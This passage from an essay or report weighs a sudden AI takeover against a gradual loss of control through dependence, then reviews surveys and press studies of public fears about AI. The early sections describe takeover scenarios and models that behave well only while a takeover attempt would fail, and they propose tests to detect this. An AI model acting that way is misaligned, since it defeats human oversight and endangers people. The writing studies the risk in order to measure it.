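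A sudden catastrophe has to get through more barriers. An AI must cause serious harm, the harm must spread, attempts to intervene must fail, civilisation must suffer a disaster, and people must then fail to recover. Even a takeover of the world's computer networks would not be permanent if people could rebuild without them. Dependence weakens two of these barriers, since people who rely on the machines are slower to switch them off and worse at coping without them.

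### Who answered

The respondents to all these surveys were mainly people who wanted to answer. For the part of the Delphi panel that the researchers could track, 163 of 826 invited experts completed the survey, and others volunteered. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only their own subjects, so the ratings for loss of control came from people who study it, and few people spend years studying a danger they think is trivial. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

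This bias probably raises the estimates for both versions, so it gives little reason to think either is more likely. The mix of specialists on a panel could matter more, because economists might find it easier to imagine a slow loss of wages and influence, while security researchers might find it easier to imagine a break-in. The Delphi experts finished before the incidents of 2026, which might raise the ratings for AI pursuing its own goals but would not show that a takeover is more likely than a slow decline.

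### Evidence that would separate the two

Better surveys would help a little, though experts would still be guessing about events that have no precedent. Researchers could ask about mutually exclusive outcomes over several decades, and ask separately how likely each step is. They could also describe the outcomes in plain language instead of borrowing options from essays that many respondents have read.

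Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes. This would track the transfer of authority, but it would be more informative to record what happens when a hospital, ministry or company tries to take a decision back from AI, because that would show whether dependence is becoming permanent. If nine in ten such attempts succeeded today and only half succeeded in ten years' time, even though the AI systems had behaved perfectly throughout, that would be strong evidence for gradual loss of control. If decisions remained easy to take back, even very widespread reliance on AI would be more like ordinary reliance on specialists such as plumbers.

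The most useful evidence for a sudden takeover would be AI behaviour that depends on the chance of winning a conflict with people. Researchers could test for this by adapting the method Højmark and colleagues used to detect reward-seeking. They would teach one copy of a model that AI systems would now win such a conflict, and another copy that AI systems would lose. If only the first copy started to resist instructions, there would be reason to expect good behaviour to end abruptly once AI became strong enough to win.

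The speed of progress matters as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

A sudden takeover becomes more plausible if $G$ can jump within weeks, before anyone has time to test new safeguards. The formula is only shorthand, because neither quantity has agreed units. Researchers can still check whether dangerous abilities arrive in small steps from one model to the next or several at once.

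The gradual version is easier to check in advance because it should produce many partial cases, such as a town or an industry that tries to do without its AI systems and can't. A sudden takeover might give no such warning, so a decade without incidents would be about as consistent with that risk as with no danger. If Christiano's "bang" scenario is right, researchers should find both that dependence on AI is becoming harder to reverse and that models behave well only while they expect a takeover attempt to fail.

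## What the public fears

Yudkowsky, Eden and other writers on AI risk assumed that many of their readers pictured a robot uprising. To check that assumption, a pollster would have to ask people why they think a machine might turn on them. Pollsters usually ask instead whether AI will take jobs, whether it could become too powerful, or simply whether people feel concerned, so the results can't show fears that the questions don't let people express.

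### "Scary Robots"

In their 2019 survey of the British public, Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 members of an online panel about AI and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered further questions about it. They read eight short statements in random order, one for each hope and fear in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They said which they had heard before, then rated how they felt about each, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned and ratings of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

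| Narrative | What the statement described | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | AI does more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Immortality | AI transforms medicine and people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Dominance | AI gives the military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
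| Inhumanity | AI enhances bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Alienation | People come to prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and in social life | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |

Uprising worried many people, though slightly fewer than obsolescence or alienation did. Its statement doesn't include a motive for the computers, so someone who rated it 2 might have been thinking of Skynet, Omohundro's chess robot, or a company with a very large computer. The 45% therefore measures how many people dislike the idea of a more powerful machine, and is a rough upper limit on how many had a revolt in mind.

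More surprisingly, alienation worried as many people as obsolescence, which was far better known. Only a fifth of respondents had heard of alienation, and even fewer thought it likely. If people mainly feared the stories they had heard most often, alienation should have worried far fewer of them than uprising. Across all eight statements, the correlation between how many people had heard a story and how many were concerned by it is practically zero (about 0.03). However, eight points are very few, and Ease, which is both familiar and pleasant, lowers the figure. The wordings for obsolescence and alienation overlap, so it is hard to say which of the two people feared more, but both describe people drifting into reliance on machines.

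Before showing the statements, Cave and colleagues asked respondents how they would explain AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. People can absorb a film's ideas without naming it, but one would expect different answers from a public that thinks about AI mainly through killer robots.

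Wealthier and better-educated respondents were also more likely than others to have heard of the idea of an AI uprising (47% to 39%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids illustrate even harmless news about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) uses newspaper coverage to examine whether the fear of losing control is growing, which a single survey can't show. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to label each paragraph with the hopes and concerns it expressed. Throughout the period, articles about AI were two to three times as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, but the share that mentioned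 losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

The rise is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers saw the concern in it, because requiring two would have missed too many mentions. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Such mistakes would create a false trend only if the workers made more of them on recent articles, but they do make the size of the increase uncertain.

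Fast and Horvitz defined the concern as humans losing control of powerful AI systems and gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. Their other categories included lost jobs, weapons, and people merging with machines, but none covered lost skills or loneliness. A columnist's worry in 1995 that children would forget how to do arithmetic would not have clearly fit any category, so the study can't show whether fear of dependence grew faster or slower than fear of a takeover.

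Newspaper text also records what journalists chose to print and whom they chose to quote. One of the study's examples of the growing fear is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Horvitz had co-chaired their panel. Another describes the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The rise may therefore show that prominent people were talking to reporters about losing control, whatever ordinary readers thought. And a mention needn't express fear. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, points out that journalists use Skynet both to dramatise the threat and to make fun of people who believe in it.

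To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control followed a similar pattern there. This is some evidence that the concern had spread to the public, or at least to Reddit users, but they often discuss the news, so their posts may partly reflect press coverage.

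### What people name when nobody gives them a list

The most useful recent poll let people describe the danger themselves. In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that takes no policy positions. They asked people to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Those people then gave their main reason in their own words:

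- 27% said that AI would weaken human abilities or connections, for example by making people lazy
- 18% mentioned false or unreliable information
- 17% doubted that people could control AI
- 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses
- 9% mentioned lost jobs, a figure that New Space Economy (2025) adds in its account of the poll.

About 15% of all adults named weakened abilities or connections, the most common answer, and about 10% named control. The most common answer is close to overdomestication. One woman wrote that much of humanity is inclined to take "the path of least resistance", and that overcoming obstacles forms character. Her concern resembles Lankester's worry that people could become intellectual barnacles.

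The category for answers about control doesn't separate people who fear robots turning on their makers from people who want quicker legislation. The one answer Kennedy and colleagues print from this category is by a man in his sixties who expects AI to advance faster than society can regulate it. Others in the group may well have written about rebellion.

Direct questions produce much larger numbers. Only about 5% of all adults gave job loss as their main reason for seeing high risks. A year later, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer. Worry about jobs had grown, but 64% had already given that answer in 2024, so most of the gap between 5% and 71% comes from the question. People can expect something, and even dread it,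 without considering it the main danger. Many would probably also say yes if asked directly whether robots might one day rebel.

The same pattern appears in answers about survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association poll in which 36% of the British public agreed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. The table shows this result beside the American ones, with the questions slightly shortened.

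| Fear the question can capture | What pollsters asked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | How concerned are you that people will get worse at doing things on their own? | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | 51% extremely or very concerned |
| Lost skills | Will AI make people better or worse at thinking creatively? | Same | 53% worse, 16% better |
| Lost relationships | Will AI make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships? | Same | 50% worse, 5% better |
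| Lack of personal control | How much control do you have over whether AI is used in your life? | Same | 57% not much or none |
| Lost work | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs? | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Danger to humanity, from any cause | Does AI threaten humanity's long-term survival? | British public, 2016 | 36% yes |

None of these questions mentions a motive for the machine. People who expect a resentful robot, a badly specified goal or a nuclear war started by a faulty program would all answer yes to the last one. Questions about extinction have the same limitation. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) repeated a question that the polling company YouGov had asked in April 2023, about whether people were concerned that AI could end the human race. It found slightly more concern than YouGov had, but neither poll shows how respondents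 thought this would happen.

Some surveys are designed in a way that excludes most of these fears. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked 3,513 UK residents about eight specific uses of AI. This is a sensible way to find out where people want safeguards now, but participants could name a machine uprising or a slow loss of human influence as their greatest worry only if it came up under one of those eight uses.

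### Control over AI, and over the people who make it

"Control" has at least two meanings in these polls. Researchers usually use it to mean that an AI system does what people intend and lets them correct it. But when Kennedy and colleagues polled Americans, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more say in how it is used. A person might lack this second kind of control even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly.

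British respondents made the same complaint. In a survey by Cave and colleagues, about 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, some said they lacked the expertise, and others said that companies and governments never listen. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" These respondents feel that other people already control AI's development, so their worry is closer to what the Delphi experts called power centralisation than to a takeover by machines.

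People also seem to expect dependence to harm others more than themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half of them used chatbots. Of all adults, 21% said chatbots helped their own creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. For relationships, 6% reported help and 7% harm, and most users saw no effect. Yet the year before, half of Americans had predicted that AI would make people worse at both.

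Several explanations could reconcile these answers. People who expect harm from chatbots may not use them, the harm may come later, or people may be too pessimistic about everybody else. Mitelut and colleagues would add that users might not notice a gradual change in what they want. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and self-reports are a poor measure of whether somebody has lost an ability. But the answers suggest that the public's most common fear is, for now, mostly a prediction about other people.

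Robots do not dominate what people now think of as AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked the same sample which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). About three in ten named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including people who mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001*.

### Whether frightened people imagine a mind

A machine needs some sort of mind to resent anybody, so if people fear AI because they imagine a resentful servant, those who attribute more of a mind to it should tend to be more afraid. A 2023 survey by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis allows a rough test. They questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July, as a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey run by the nonprofit Sentience Institute.

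In the study, people who saw AI as more threatening, or as a greater risk to humanity's existence, tended to attribute less of a mind to language models and to care less about how people treat AI.

This finding counts against the revolt framing, but less strongly than it first appears. The study's measure of "mind" was an average of 14 capacities, which included upholding human values and being friendly as well as seeking power and having motives of its own. People who trust AI might have given it high scores because of the friendlier capacities. The questions were also about current language models, and someone could think these have no mind and still fear later systems.

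The answers did fall into two groups, one covering power-seeking, having motives and choosing goals, and the other covering feelings and emotions. So respondents could credit a model with aims of its own without crediting it with feelings, which is roughly the difference between Omohundro's chess robot and Radius. It would be more informative to know which group goes with fear.

In the next AIMS survey, in late 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample thought that sentient AI, the kind that could resent people, already existed, and another 38% weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Among people with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing it. A ban would prevent both resentful and suffering machines, and the survey didn't measure which of these outcomes respondents wanted to avoid.

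These figures depend on who answers. The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. This group was similar to the first in age and sex, but knew more about AI and saw it as less of a threat. Only 11% thought sentient AI existed, and 57% supported the ban. A nine-point gap between two polls may therefore be due more to how participants were recruited than to a change in public fears.

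### Japan and the friendly robot

Many writers explain a country's attitude to AI by its popular stories. They argue that Americans grew up with the Terminator, while Japanese people grew up with Astro Boy, a kind and heroic robot child who first appeared in a 1950s comic.

Surveys show large differences between countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned. These differences fit the argument about stories, but they fit many other explanations equally well, because countries also differ in how much people trust their government to regulate AI, how secure their jobs are, and what new technology has done for them in the past.

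In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a study in which 467 people from seven countries completed a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected. About half of the participants belonged to online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries. Even so, the results are not what we would expect if, as the stereotype has it, Hollywood had taught Americans to fear robots and Astro Boy had taught the Japanese to love them.

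Timing is a further problem for the explanation. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% were by early August 2023. The figure has hardly changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. The robot stories Americans knew can't have changed much in those eight months. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and warnings from AI researchers were widely reported the following spring. Stories may still influence how people interpret such events, but they don't explain why concern rose when it did.

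The results by age show the same pattern. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, a smaller share than among older adults. By 2026 the figure had risen to 55%. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, and their fears about it are rather everyday ones. In 2025, 61% of them expected AI to make people worse at creative thinking, compared with 42% of people aged 65 and over.

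### Whether fiction changes opinions

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans trusted AI more, felt more positive about it, and were more willing to support a bill of rights for sentient AI. This is not what one would expect if films teach people to fear AI. The belief that reality was coming to resemble science fiction correlated weakly with perceiving more risk, and more strongly with trust and positive feelings.

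Correlations like these can't show how the stories affected readers' attitudes. People who already like technology may choose to read about robots, and the stories might still make them a little more nervous than they would otherwise have been. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis recommend experiments for this reason.

One field experiment shows that fiction can make a machine less frightening. In *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel report that people who read a short story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than people who had read an information leaflet. But a robot's eeriness is very different from the risk of losing control of AI, and a first impression may not last.

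An experiment on the revolt framing would have to randomly assign people to stories with different plots, such as a robot that resents its owners, a robot that pursues a bad goal and a robot that does everything for its owners. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask participants what might go wrong with AI and why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points, from roughly 50% to 55%, each group would need about 1,600 people, more than Cave and colleagues had in their whole survey. Most participants would already have seen *The Terminator*, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more story.

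### The researchers' picture of the public

Researchers have some reason to think the public debate dwells on extreme dangers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe it as "dominated by a few powerful voices", and surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether those voices were typical. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that existential threat was not the main concern for most of the researchers. Most members of the public don't volunteer it as their main concern either. The fear that gets the most headlines may be a minority view in both groups, and each group could easily mistake the headlines for the other's opinion.

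The public does fear losing control of AI. Nearly half of British respondents disliked the thought of computers more powerful than people. But when Americans answered in their own words, more of them described people becoming less capable or less close to each other, which is nearer to Forster's story than to Čapek's. The pollsters didn't ask whether people expect machines to resent them, so the number who do is unknown. Researchers who open by explaining that AI won't hate anybody may be correcting a fairly uncommon belief, and they don't address the fear people mention most often.
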